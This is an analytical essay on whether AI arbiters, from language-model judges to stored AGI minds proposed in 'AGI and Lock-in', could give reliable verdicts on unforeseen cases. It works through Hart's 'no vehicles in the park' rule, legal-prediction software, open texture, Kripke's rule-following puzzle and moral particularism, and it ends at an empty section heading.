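# Can AI Systems Give Reliable, Unambiguous Judgments on Novel Situations? Consistency and the Delegation of Decisions

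## What counts as a reliable and unambiguous judgment

Courts, referees, clergy and civil servants often have to decide what a rule requires in a case that its drafters did not foresee. Some writers now ask whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do that work, and keep doing it long after the people who set it up have died. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which analyses how advanced AI might keep institutions stable for very long periods, suggests that people could design and store new AGI minds that "would give (mostly) unambiguous judgments of novel situations". It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

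Such a system would be an AI arbiter, meaning that its verdicts would settle what a rule or a set of values requires. A verdict is a judge's answer on one case, such as "allowed" or "not allowed". Whether anyone should trust an AI arbiter depends on what "unambiguous" means and what more "reliable" requires. The two words cover at least four properties, and a system can have some of them and still be useless.

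### A drone over the park

Decades after a town puts up a sign reading "No vehicles in the park", a delivery drone hovers over the lawn, lowers a parcel to someone at a picnic and flies off without landing. Did the drone break the rule?

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made up the rule forbidding vehicles in a public park for a lecture at Harvard in 1957. Hart thought the rule clearly kept out cars but left bicycles, roller skates and airplanes open to argument. General words like "vehicle" have clear uses but leave some possible cases undecided, which is known as open texture. Schauer, in the *New York University Law Review*, calls Hart's example "the most famous hypothetical in the common law world". Blackman (2015), in *No Drones at Mt. Rushmore*, updated it by asking whether a drone would be a vehicle.

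The evidence is mixed on whether an airplane counts as a vehicle. In 1931 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a stolen airplane was a "motor vehicle" under a theft law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that it was not, because in everyday speech the word calls up "a thing moving on land". Ordinary speakers today seem to disagree. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, asked people whether various things were vehicles, and most said airplanes were. The same research used a list of the words that appear most often near "vehicle" in online news, which includes "unmanned" and "aerial".

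The drone is a novel case, meaning that the people who wrote the rule did not consider it and no earlier decision closely matches it. A case can be novel without involving a new invention. Airplanes were familiar by 1919, when Congress passed the theft law, but as Holmes noted, nobody had mentioned them in the debates.

American national parks faced a real case of this problem with drones. The National Park Service's *Policy Memorandum 14-05* (2014) explains that park regulations banned aircraft but defined them as devices for human flight, so the ban did not cover unmanned drones. A separate rule, which Imaging Resource reprinted in *National Park Service keep your noisy drones out of our soundscape* (2014), banned delivering or retrieving anything by "parachute, helicopter, or other airborne means". That rule would cover a drone delivering a parcel. Yosemite wanted it to cover drones with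 cameras too and argued, as Vice reported, that a drone delivers itself. The law professor Greg McNeal asked whether the drafters had intended that. The agency eventually accepted that its old rules covered drones only in some circumstances, and ordered every park superintendent to issue a new ban by August 20, 2014.

### Definite and repeatable answers are cheap

A judge is unambiguous if it gives one definite verdict on a case, whether or not that verdict is right. "It depends" is not a definite verdict, but almost anyone can give one by agreeing to answer yes or no. The programmer David Turner built an online game that gives players the park rule and asks whether various things break it. One commenter found every answer "crystal-clear". Luu analyzed the data in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* and found that 36,902 people had given 9,432 different sets of answers. The most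 common set, which the commenter thought obvious, came from 11.7% of them. The next two most common sets differed only over a non-working Second World War tank in a memorial. Because the players all gave definite answers but often disagreed, a definite answer is poor evidence that the rule itself settles the case.

Repeatability means that the same input gives the same verdict each time. A few lines of code can achieve this. For example, a program could put the text of a case through a hash function, a standard routine that scrambles any text into a number, and then print "allowed" if the number is even and "not allowed" if it is odd. Given the description of the drone, it would return a single verdict, and the same one every time. It would work as well on novel cases as on familiar ones, because it doesn't use the meaning of the text. But changing "hovers" to "floats" would produce an unrelated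 number, so a rewording like this would flip the verdict about half the time.

That program is unambiguous in the strict sense, but nobody wants it as an arbiter. *AGI and Lock-in* certainly requires more, since the minds it describes would study what their founders meant.

### How a language model produces a verdict

The AI judges that researchers now test are mostly language models, the systems behind chatbots. A language model asked to give verdicts is called a judge model. It uses a set of weights, often billions of numbers, which a computer combines with the input text to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The developer sets the weights by having the model predict enormous amounts of text and adjusting them after its errors. The developer then trains the model further on examples, ratings and scored tasks so that it follows instructions. The weights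 stay fixed in ordinary use.

The prompt, the text that the model receives, changes from case to case. In the park example, it would contain the rule, a description of the drone and an instruction to answer "allowed" or "not allowed". The weights contain no list of verdicts, so the computer works out the answer each time from the weights and the whole prompt, including its phrasing.

Software then usually draws a word at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the likelier words. At temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the model gives "allowed" a probability of 60% and "not allowed" 40%. At temperature 1, two runs agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and ten runs all agree less than 1% of the time. At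 temperature 0.5 the split becomes roughly 69 to 31. As the temperature falls to zero, the software always picks the likelier word, so the verdict becomes repeatable, at least in theory. The model's original split is still 60–40, but repeated runs no longer show it. A change of phrasing that shifts that split to 49–51 now reverses the verdict every time.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, measured this kind of variation by having GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, score 200 items per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That was narrow enough to distinguish good models from bad ones, but about as wide as the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. Individual verdicts can also flip while the average over 200 cases hardly changes, which matters to the person with the parcel, who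 gets only one verdict.

Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer. The model uses that text to compute its final verdict, so a run that starts with the noise of the rotors may end differently from one that starts with the dictionary. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, describes these written traces as only partially transparent, so they are incomplete evidence of how a model reached its verdict.

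### Holding still and moving when it matters

Invariance means that the verdict stays the same when only irrelevant details change, such as wording or order. The even-number program fails this test, but a judge that answers "not allowed" to everything passes it perfectly, even though it bans prams as well as lorries.

A good judge must also change its verdict when something relevant changes. Under the old American park rules, strapping a parcel to a drone was enough to change the verdict. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), a reply to Hart, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a wartime truck on a pedestal in the park. He asked whether the truck, which is in perfect working order, still falls under the rule. A judge that treats the mounted truck just as it would treat the same truck driving across the lawn may have missed the one relevant difference.

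Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure the two demands with two probabilities. *S* is the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it, and *R* is the probability that it changes after an edit that should. A judge that never changes its verdict scores (1, 0), and one that changes it after every edit scores (0, 1). The even-number program scores near (½, ½). In all three cases *S* + *R* = 1, as it does for any judge whose chance of changing its verdict does not depend on whether the edit matters. Neither number limits the other, so a long record of success on invariance tests does not show whether a judge responds to relevant changes.

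Chen and colleagues asked seven judge models whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and three human readers decided which edits changed what a claim asserted. On average, the models kept their verdict after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Deleting a hedge, so that "may improve" becomes "improves", changed the verdict only 21% of the time. The best of the seven, Claude Haiku 4.5, still missed more than 40% of the relevant changes. These were small, cheap models, well short of the strongest available in 2026, and the task was narrow. The result is better read as a warning that invariance tests don't check whether a model responds to relevant changes than as a measure of how well AI can judge.

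In all such tests, somebody has to decide what is irrelevant. A switch from formal to casual language is irrelevant when judging whether a claim is true, but decisive when judging its tone. Chen and colleagues had to drop two types of edit, wordy padding and small added explanations, because their readers disagreed about them too often. One reader usually thought that naming a thing more precisely changed the claim, while the other two hardly ever did.

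Moral cases are harder still. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features that shift human verdicts on what is permissible, including how closely the people involved are related and how the outcome is framed. Some of these look like bias and others like good reasons. A judge who reads the sign literally will say it doesn't matter whether the drone is carrying insulin or sandwiches, but one who considers the sign's purpose may well say it does.

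*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) altered 1,000 moral cases in ways meant to preserve their moral structure, then checked whether eight models still identified the same morally relevant features. The number of features they listed often changed, but the content stayed largely stable. Even so, the paper concludes that such tests are better at catching failures than at certifying success.

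### Fidelity to what, and to whom

A judge can be consistent and sensitive to relevant changes and still be wrong every time. For example, a judge that always returns the opposite of the right verdict would let lorries in and turn walkers away. Its verdict stays the same under every irrelevant edit and changes under every relevant one, so it scores a perfect (1, 1), but it lacks fidelity. A verdict has fidelity when it matches what the source of the rule or values meant, or would have said. A reliable judge has repeatability, invariance and fidelity.

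Researchers use the word more loosely. Chen and colleagues use "reliable" to mean only steady, while *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) breaks reliability into four parts, including accuracy, resistance to bias and whether the judges on a panel make the same mistakes. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first checks whether a judge model is consistent across different prompts, and compares it with human judgment only if it passes. That order is sensible because if the verdict on the drone depends on the phrasing, there is no single verdict to compare with a human's.

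The phrase "meant, or would have said" covers two approaches that judges and legal scholars have long disagreed about. Holmes refused to extend the theft law to airplanes on the guess that Congress would have chosen broader words if it had thought of them. He held that people deserve fair warning in language they can understand. Fuller looked to the law's purpose instead. He imagined a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man nods off sitting upright while waiting for a late train at 3 a.m. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fines only the second man has been unfaithful to the law, and clearly expected the answer no. For the drone, Holmes's approach would start from what "vehicle" brings to mind, and Fuller's from quiet and safety in the park. Whoever sets up an AI arbiter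 has to choose between these approaches, or rank them, before anyone can measure its fidelity.

Even ordinary meaning, a more modest standard, is hard to determine with a fixed procedure. Tobia gave one group of people a dictionary definition of "vehicle" and another group data on how news writers use the word, replacing it with "ailac" so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. A third group simply answered questions about vehicles. Only half of the people given the news data counted a bus as an ailac. Across the experiments, judgments based on dictionaries and usage data differed from ordinary judgments 20–35% of the time on average, and 80–100% of the time on the hardest examples.

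A language model may come closer. Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, had GPT-4o simulate Tobia's 2,835 participants, and the spread of its answers did not differ statistically significantly from theirs. But a model that reproduces public opinion accurately also reproduces the disagreement. If 70% of people would call the drone a vehicle, somebody still has to decide whether 70% is enough, and which year's speakers count. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out that the possible meanings of "vehicle" have changed dramatically over the decades, and that we cannot know by intuition when they came to include drones.

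An arbiter could also apply a foolish rule with perfect fidelity, so fidelity doesn't show that the rule is good. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) makes this distinction for moral judgment, separating whether a model applies an adopted framework coherently from which framework it ought to adopt.

An examiner can check an arbiter's fidelity on familiar cases against recorded decisions, but there is no record for the drone, and the people who put up the sign may be dead. Any confidence in the verdict has to come indirectly, from how the arbiter does on cases with known answers and how it reaches those answers. In a 2026 *Nature* paper described by the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities take a similar view of moral advice. They argue that proof of competence, including how and why a model responds as it does, is probably the best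 evidence that the model will perform reliably at scale, and that current tests do not yet provide this proof.

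## The argument that a stored AI mind could settle unforeseen cases

Once the people who put up the park sign have died, nobody can ask them about the drone, and the sign is only five words long. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes that the founders of an institution teach their values to an AI mind and store exact copies of it, so that later generations can ask it about new cases. The values could be almost anything, such as making all decisions democratically, banning certain weapons or revering a particular religion.

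Lukas Finnveden was the lead author, Carl Shulman contributed many of the ideas, and parts of the text began as an unfinished report by Jess Riedel. Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) had already reviewed the arguments about whether a stable AGI could fix its goals permanently. The three argue that such institutions would be feasible once AGI exists, but mostly leave aside whether anyone will or should build them.

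### Why a mind would record more than a text

The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world because they wrote things down. But we can't determine what they would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies raise, because they didn't record their views in enough detail. A longer text helps only with the cases that its drafters think of. The town could add clauses about bicycles, prams and war memorials and still not cover drones.

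A mind can answer a question that nobody has asked before. People often rely on this while the founders are alive. For example, a park keeper who is unsure about the sign can telephone the councillor who drafted it. The most literal way to keep that councillor available would be whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular person's brain. An emulation would preserve the councillor's values in great detail, but also human failings. Several copies of one person might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict, and human values often drift for no good reason. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect newly designed AGI to arrive before emulation, so their argument relies mainly on designed minds.

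A designed mind would have to learn the founders' values. It could talk with them at length about how to interpret each concept in many different edge cases, until it understood well what the institution was for. It would also hold a huge amount of data about the founders, which it could use later to predict what they would have thought.

For the park, this might mean asking the town council questions for months, such as whether an ambulance may cross the lawn or a child may drive a toy electric car on the path. The councillors might forbid a fast, silent electric cart but allow a slow, noisy mower. The sign alone doesn't show whether they cared more about danger or noise, but a few hundred answers like these probably would. A mind that had learned which mattered more to them could apply that to a machine no councillor had ever seen.

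The whole argument depends on an inference from the answered cases to the drone. The inference is fairly safe if the drone raises only considerations that the councillors have already weighed, such as danger and noise. It is much less safe if the drone also films people on the lawn and nobody asked the council about privacy. Two minds could agree with every recorded answer and still disagree about the camera. Asking more questions would leave less room for such disagreements, but the founders can't answer questions about things that nobody has imagined.

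Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) applies the argument to a constitution. A government would train an AGI to understand the constitution, store copies of its weights in several places, and reload the original to check that later systems still followed the constitution. Forethought compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them directly, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. But in 1791 Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. A mind trained on both men's views could give a single answer, but somebody would first have to decide how it should weigh those views.

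### Keeping the stored mind intact

A digital mind would be a very long string of bits, or zeros and ones, and hardware occasionally flips one by accident. Digital error correction repairs such damage. The simplest method is to store every bit several times and go with the majority. Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of

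3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. With five copies the figure falls to about 0.001%, and with seven to about 0.00003%. Each extra pair of copies cuts the risk roughly thirtyfold. Engineers also have more efficient codes than plain repetition. Under certain assumptions, a result called the noisy-channel theorem guarantees that a long enough message can have as small a chance of error as anyone likes, while taking up only a fixed multiple of its original space.

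The computer also has to make repairs regularly, or flipped bits pile up until the majority is wrong. In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years, with at least 99% confidence. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day, and assumed that the computer resets every bit to the majority of its copies once a day. With a single copy, each bit has a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years. With three copies, almost every bit survives, but about a million of the petabyte's bits would still go wrong. With five copies, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

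Earthquakes and careless deletions can destroy all five copies at once, so Finnveden added backups at five sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and the other sites restore it within a day, the chance that all five ever fail together in a billion years is about 0.04%. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. Storing all of a civilization's data this way would be a heavy burden, but Finnveden thinks it would be easy for a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. A language model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fill only 0.002 petabytes.

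The same method works for calculation. Several pieces of hardware perform each step, and the most common result is used in the next one. A calculation of *w* steps takes a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even for enormous calculations. So the stored mind could both survive and run as designed.

These methods assume that the machine works with discrete numbers, as almost all AI systems now do, and that small errors occur independently. They also need a society that supplies electricity and replaces old drives, since error correction can't recover data from a neglected hard drive that has lost its magnetism. Under those conditions, this part of the argument is the most convincing. Even if the true error rate were ten times Finnveden's estimate, two more copies of each bit would more than compensate.

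But error correction protects only the stored program and its calculations, and doesn't improve the program's judgment. The even-number program would survive for a billion years just as well, and its verdicts would still be arbitrary. Majority voting removes errors that affect the copies separately, but if the mind misunderstood what the council wanted, every copy will share that misunderstanding and vote the same way. Error correction also doesn't stop a mind's values from shifting as it learns new facts, which is why *AGI and Lock-in* suggests restarting a fresh copy for difficult decisions.

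Another reader in the same discussion gave a more elaborate example, in which a civilization has permanently adopted the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument for a new design of matter that seems to yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but the civilization's AIs all accept it because they share a flaw in reasoning, and they start building something that nobody wanted. Storing the AIs perfectly would have preserved this flaw too.

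Finnveden broadly agreed and replied that a civilization could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AIs review the arguments. His best guess was that a competent civilization aiming for correctness would probably succeed, at least in areas where correctness is well defined. This reply is reasonable for the pleasure machine, because there is a fact about how much pleasure it produces, but less reassuring for the drone, because people disagree about whether the rule has a correct application there.

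### One interpreter for everyone

A large institution would run many AI systems, and each could interpret the founders' values for itself. *AGI and Lock-in* instead favours a central interpreter whose readings all the other systems would follow. Where the values give no clear answer, a single shared judgment may be enough. If each system made its own judgment, they might end up with slightly different values, and the resulting conflict could cause much bigger problems than a debatable judgment would.

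Suppose the delivery company's AI reads the sign as allowing drones, while the park's AI reads it as banning them and sends a machine to catch them in nets. A single ruling either way would end the conflict. People accept this reasoning about driving, where agreeing on a side of the road matters far more than which side it is. A central interpreter is a single point of failure, but the institution could consult several and have them settle their disagreements before anyone acted on the result.

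This is a good argument for having one interpreter, but it weakens the claim about unambiguous judgments. When the founders' values don't favour either answer, the interpreter makes the verdict definite by choosing one. An institution that mainly needs its parts to work together can accept this. But founders who wanted the future to follow their wishes would get less than they hoped for, because they may have had no wish about such cases.

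This hardly matters with parcels. But suppose the founders wanted all decisions made democratically, and the interpreter has to rule on whether millions of copies of an AI system may vote. Even if everyone followed the ruling peacefully, it would still determine who governs.

### How much alignment would be enough

All of this requires AI that has the intended values. Getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend is called the alignment problem, and *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that nobody has solved it. People currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling other people.

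Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a limited form of alignment would be enough. Under their definition, an aligned system must, on average, be at least as good at achieving the goal as an exceptionally competent and highly motivated human. Any failures must be accidental, so the system never acts with the aim of undermining the institution.

They give several reasons to think people could eventually meet this standard. The argument requires only roughly human-level AI, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. Developers could take as long as they needed, test each system in many simulated situations, and choose designs whose inner workings they could inspect. They could also have systems supervise one another, so some essential tasks might not need a perfectly aligned system. Human institutions are already fairly stable, even though their staff's goals are often far from the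 institution's own, so an institution whose AI systems basically shared its goal would start with a large advantage over them.

Most of these reasons assume plenty of time. In the online discussion, Finnveden said that aligning AI in a realistic scenario with limited time was still a hard problem, and that the document offered no new way to do it.

The standard also suits a whole institution better than it suits an arbiter. If a supply system accidentally orders too much steel, another system will probably notice, and the institution will carry on. But when an arbiter accidentally misjudges what the founders meant, its mistake becomes the official reading. Other systems could challenge that reading only if they had an independent way of knowing what the founders meant, and a central interpreter exists so that they can defer to it. An arbiter could therefore be loyal, competent and stable,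 and still lack fidelity in the cases that nobody else can check.

### What "mostly" leaves open

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that the judgments would be "(mostly) unambiguous", so they accept that some cases would remain unclear. If the world has changed a lot, they explain, the arbiter needs a briefing on the facts and arguments required to judge the case. There may be many ways to summarize a complex situation, and different summaries could lead to different verdicts. They think that comparing the verdicts of several copies with different briefings would greatly reduce this arbitrariness but might not remove all of it. An extremely cautious institution could halt technological progress so that it never faced a case that its values couldn't settle.

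The writers call two parts of the argument solid: that people could preserve detailed information about values, and that an institution which already dominated the world could defend itself against outside disruption. They are somewhat less certain that people could build AI with the intended values and keep it that way. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, partly because it could stagnate.

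This ranking places the claim about novel cases under preserving information, one of the two parts rated solid. The calculations about copying bits do make storing a mind look solid, but they don't support the claim that the mind would extend its founders' values to new cases correctly, or that only one extension would count as correct. That claim depends on how well AI can learn values and generalize from them, so it deserves no more confidence than the steps about alignment, which are rated less certain.

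### The legal singularity

Some lawyers have reached a similar idea in a different way. Holmes wrote in 1897 that in the study of law "the man of the future is the man of statistics". In *The Path of the Law*, Alarie (2016) argued that plentiful data and better machine learning were bringing that future about. Benjamin Alarie and Abdi Aidid, law professors at the University of Toronto, developed the idea in a 2023 book on what they call the legal singularity. The book's central prediction, quoted in Alschner's (2023) review, *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, is that law will reach "functional completeness", so that "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution".

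In their picture, computers would replace vague general rules with detailed instructions for each situation, called microdirectives. A speed limit, for example, might change with the traffic or the driver's experience. In the park, the drone's operator would learn before take-off whether this drone could deliver this parcel at this hour, and nobody would have to argue about the word "vehicle". The law would be far more complicated than it is today but easier to know, because anyone could ask what it required of them.

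The main evidence that this is feasible comes from software that predicts court decisions. Markou (2026), in *Engineered Autopoiesis*, a critique published by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Business Research, notes that Aidid and Alarie's models exceed 90% accuracy on one American tax doctrine. These models extrapolate from judges' past decisions, and developers would keep updating them, whereas a stored mind would preserve what particular founders meant.

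Alschner, who is sympathetic to the book, doubts that prediction can make the law complete. A statistical model, like a lawyer advising a client, offers a best guess about what a court will do. A model that classifies workers correctly in four cases out of five doesn't make the law certain for the fifth worker. Logical rules written directly in code would give certain answers, but the law is so messy that writing them is laborious and often impossible.

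A government could avoid this problem by declaring that the model's prediction is the law. A 60% chance that a court would ban the drone would then become a definite ban. But the verdict would be definite because an authority had chosen it, as with the central interpreter.

Aidid and Alarie sometimes describe a more modest goal. In *The Legal Singularity*, a University of Toronto news article about their book, Alarie calls the singularity an ongoing process of improvement rather than a final destination, and says that better information would help judges exercise their discretion. But according to Alschner, the book itself speculates that a mix of automated systems and crowdsourced human judgment could replace today's judiciary.

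Markou's critique begins with novel cases. He thinks a model trained on past decisions can learn the patterns in them but misses how lawyers extend old precedents to facts that nobody has seen before, and sometimes break with a precedent in the act of applying it. He cites Reuben Binns's point that a new ruling can overturn an old precedent, whereas a new data point is only added to the rest of a model's training data. On this view, 90% accuracy on tax cases that resemble earlier tax cases is weak evidence about the drone.

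That is a fair criticism of the prediction software. It has less force against a language model, which can read a single new ruling in its prompt and reason from it, or against the AGI that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind. Alschner was surprised that a book published in 2023 hardly mentioned large language models. Markou grants that computers will probably overcome their present limits in some form, and says his main argument doesn't depend on those limits.

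Markou also argues that automation moves discretion elsewhere without reducing it, an objection that applies to any AI arbiter. Somebody has to choose the training data, decide which facts the system records, set the thresholds and handle the exceptions. An engineer who has the system record a drone's weight but not its noise has decided what the park rule is for, and a picnicker would find it hard to challenge that decision in court. The founders of a stored mind would similarly have to choose which edge cases to discuss and whose answers to count.

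Markou mainly argues that even a perfect version of the system would be a substitute for law. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw law as a process in which rulings, arguments and appeals build on one another and revise the rules as they go. In reply to earlier critics, Aidid and Alarie say that computational law, like ordinary legal reasoning, is built from established rules and established facts. Markou thinks something is law because of how people connect and revise those rules and facts. This takes time, reasons and chances to object, which he calls "structured friction".

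He accepts that courts are slow, expensive and hard for many people to use, and that someone might reasonably prefer the substitute. His objection is that the people who use the park would lose the chance to argue in court that the rule should now mean something else, even if the machine ruled on every drone as the council would have.

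## The argument that rules and values do not settle every case

Markou objects even to a machine whose rulings match the council's. An older argument, from philosophy and law, is that rules and values do not settle every case. In one version, some cases have no faithful verdict, because neither the rule's words nor its authors' aims extend that far. In the other, a faithful verdict exists, but no finite record of rules, examples and past answers is enough to determine it. Even a better mind could not find a verdict that does not exist, but a mind might still reach one that the record leaves open, for instance by sharing the founders' sense of what matters.

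### Waismann's cat and Hart's toy car

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. On the strict definition in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019), a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagined finding a cat next door that later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. English speakers' past use of the word "cat" does not determine whether this would be an extraordinary cat or a new species, because they have always assumed that cats do not do these things.

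Waismann thought this was different from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people's use of it fluctuates, and they could fix that by agreeing on a sharper definition. People use "gold" quite precisely, yet a substance might turn up that passes every chemical test for gold and also emits a new sort of radiation. People can't write a definition to address a doubt that nobody has foreseen. The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives a more realistic example. "Mother" had a definite meaning until medicine allowed one woman to produce the egg, a second to carry the child and a third to bring it up.

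For an AI arbiter, this means that the meaning of the words does not determine a faithful verdict in some novel cases. More data on how the founders used "vehicle" would not help, because none of it covers the case. Shapiro and Roberts describe how speakers respond to such cases: they decide them one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". An arbiter could do the same, but it would be adding to the founders' language, and the founders might have added something else.

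The claim has limits. Many philosophers think that a word like "gold" refers to whatever underlying nature the known samples share, so science can discover whether a new substance counts. If so, an arbiter applying a ban on mercury could be right or wrong about whether a strange new metal is mercury. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they find open texture intuitively plausible for artifacts such as cars and tables, and vehicles are artifacts. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* instead criticizes Waismann for not satisfactorily separating what a word's meaning leaves undecided from what people merely don't know. An arbiter can reduce ignorance, for example with a DNA test on the giant cat, which might settle a good deal.

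Hart brought open texture into law, and in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that language is only part of the problem. Anyone who tries to regulate conduct in advance has two handicaps, which he called "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, so they haven't decided what they want in the ones they miss. Hart gave the example of a toy car with an electric motor. A council that bans vehicles from a park has chosen peace and quiet over the convenience of motorists. If it never weighed quiet against children's pleasure in a toy car, it has no aim on that point to discover, and whoever rules on the toy car makes the aim more definite.

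A stored mind would handle ignorance of fact much better than a written rule does, because it judges each case after the case has arisen. Indeterminacy of aim is harder to escape. Even a full briefing on the toy car can't reveal how the council ranked quiet against play if the council never ranked them. The mind could predict what the councillors would have said, and if they would have given the same answer on any ordinary day, its prediction can be correct. But if they would have allowed the toy after a sunny weekend and banned it after a noisy one, there is no single answer to predict.

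In Hart's view, a judge decides such a case by comparing it with the plain ones and can defend the resemblance, so the ruling is not arbitrary, though it is still "in effect a choice". Guidelines on interpretation reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it, because they are general rules that need interpreting themselves. Hart also thought the problem was much worse in some fields than others. A rule against killing would leave an arbiter far fewer open choices than a rule requiring a "fair rate", because very few circumstances outweigh a death, whereas nobody can say what rate is fair for an industry without first studying it.

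### What a finite record can fix

Hart's doubts concern unusual cases, but Ludwig Wittgenstein raised one that seems to affect every case. In *Philosophische Untersuchungen* (*Philosophical Investigations*, 1953), he stated the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action can be made to fit the rule under some interpretation. In a 1982 book, the philosopher Saul Kripke turned this into an arithmetical puzzle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains in detail.

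Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have done fits quus as well as it fits plus, so the sceptic says you should now answer 5. You can't reply that you once instructed yourself to answer 125, because you had never considered this sum. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke on this point: "I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

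The same argument applies to the park. Suppose the council answered 300 questions before it ceased to exist, and ten novel cases have come up since. Each could go either way, so 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sets of verdicts agree with the council's record. Most of them are silly. One might ban drones on weekdays and allow them on Sundays. But the 300 answers don't establish that these sets are silly, and another 300 answers about other cases would still leave the ten cases open.

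Kripke's sceptic allows you a perfect memory of everything you have done and thought, and argues that none of it determines that you meant addition by "plus". His challenge is to whether anything fixes what you meant, not to how you know it. If the argument succeeds, no verdict on any new case, however easy, would be more faithful to the rule than its opposite. This is hardly an objection to AI arbiters in particular, because it applies equally to human judges and to schoolchildren doing sums.

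Wittgenstein called the paradox a misunderstanding. On his account, a walker usually follows a signpost without interpreting it. She reacts as she was trained to, and she counts as following it only because there is an established custom of using signposts. Communication requires people to agree in their judgments as well as in their definitions. In Kripke's version, others may say you mean plus if your answers agree with theirs in enough cases. On this view, many new cases have a faithful verdict, but the founders' record fixes it only together with a shared practice, in which people find the same continuations natural and correct one another when they stray.

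An AI arbiter might not find the same continuations natural. *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) warns that an advanced machine could interpret a rule in ways that are valid but that its makers would reject. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply Kripke's argument directly to language models. A model's training data are its finite history of use, and passing a test only adds a finite number of cases. They report that models trained on addition were almost perfect on sums of the length they had practised, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. With six known remedies, it still collapsed, but at greater lengths. Those models had evidently learned something narrower than addition, though it doesn't follow that every model must. The experiment was possible only because everyone agrees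 on the answers to long sums, and there are no agreed answers for the drone case.

Barman and colleagues also consider the appeal to shared practice, and notice that other people continually hold a speaker to a rule, while a model under test is checked only against a fixed record of judgments about fixed cases. This difference is a problem for the stored mind, because its founders would protect it from alteration so that later generations couldn't change it. That protection would also remove it from the practice of correction that, on Kripke's reading, makes some ways of continuing a rule right. Reloading the original copy doesn't help, since the original has no more access to that practice than its copies do.

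### Reasons that change sides

The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy attacks a different assumption, that good judgment consists in applying principles. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he defends particularism, the view that morality doesn't depend on true general principles. He argues mainly that a consideration that favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or may count against it. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I find out that you stole it from the library. Similarly, noise counts against a motorbike in the park, but an ambulance siren is useful because it is loud.

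Particularism is compatible with hard cases having right answers. Dancy thinks they do, and that a person of good judgment can see them, but he denies that any finite list of principles captures them all. His argument is therefore directed at constitutions and codes, and a mind that judges case by case is closer to what he recommends. But particularism also casts doubt on inferring verdicts in new cases from answered ones. A mind that has learned from 300 answers how heavily noise counts can't assume that noise will carry the same weight, or even count in the same direction, in case 301.

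Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be a mystery if right actions had no pattern in common. The reply seems strong against the idea that there is no pattern, but weaker against the idea that the pattern is too complicated to write down. A trained network can learn patterns that nobody has written down, but again, agreement on old cases can't guarantee that it has learned the founders' pattern.

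### Right answers and useful answers

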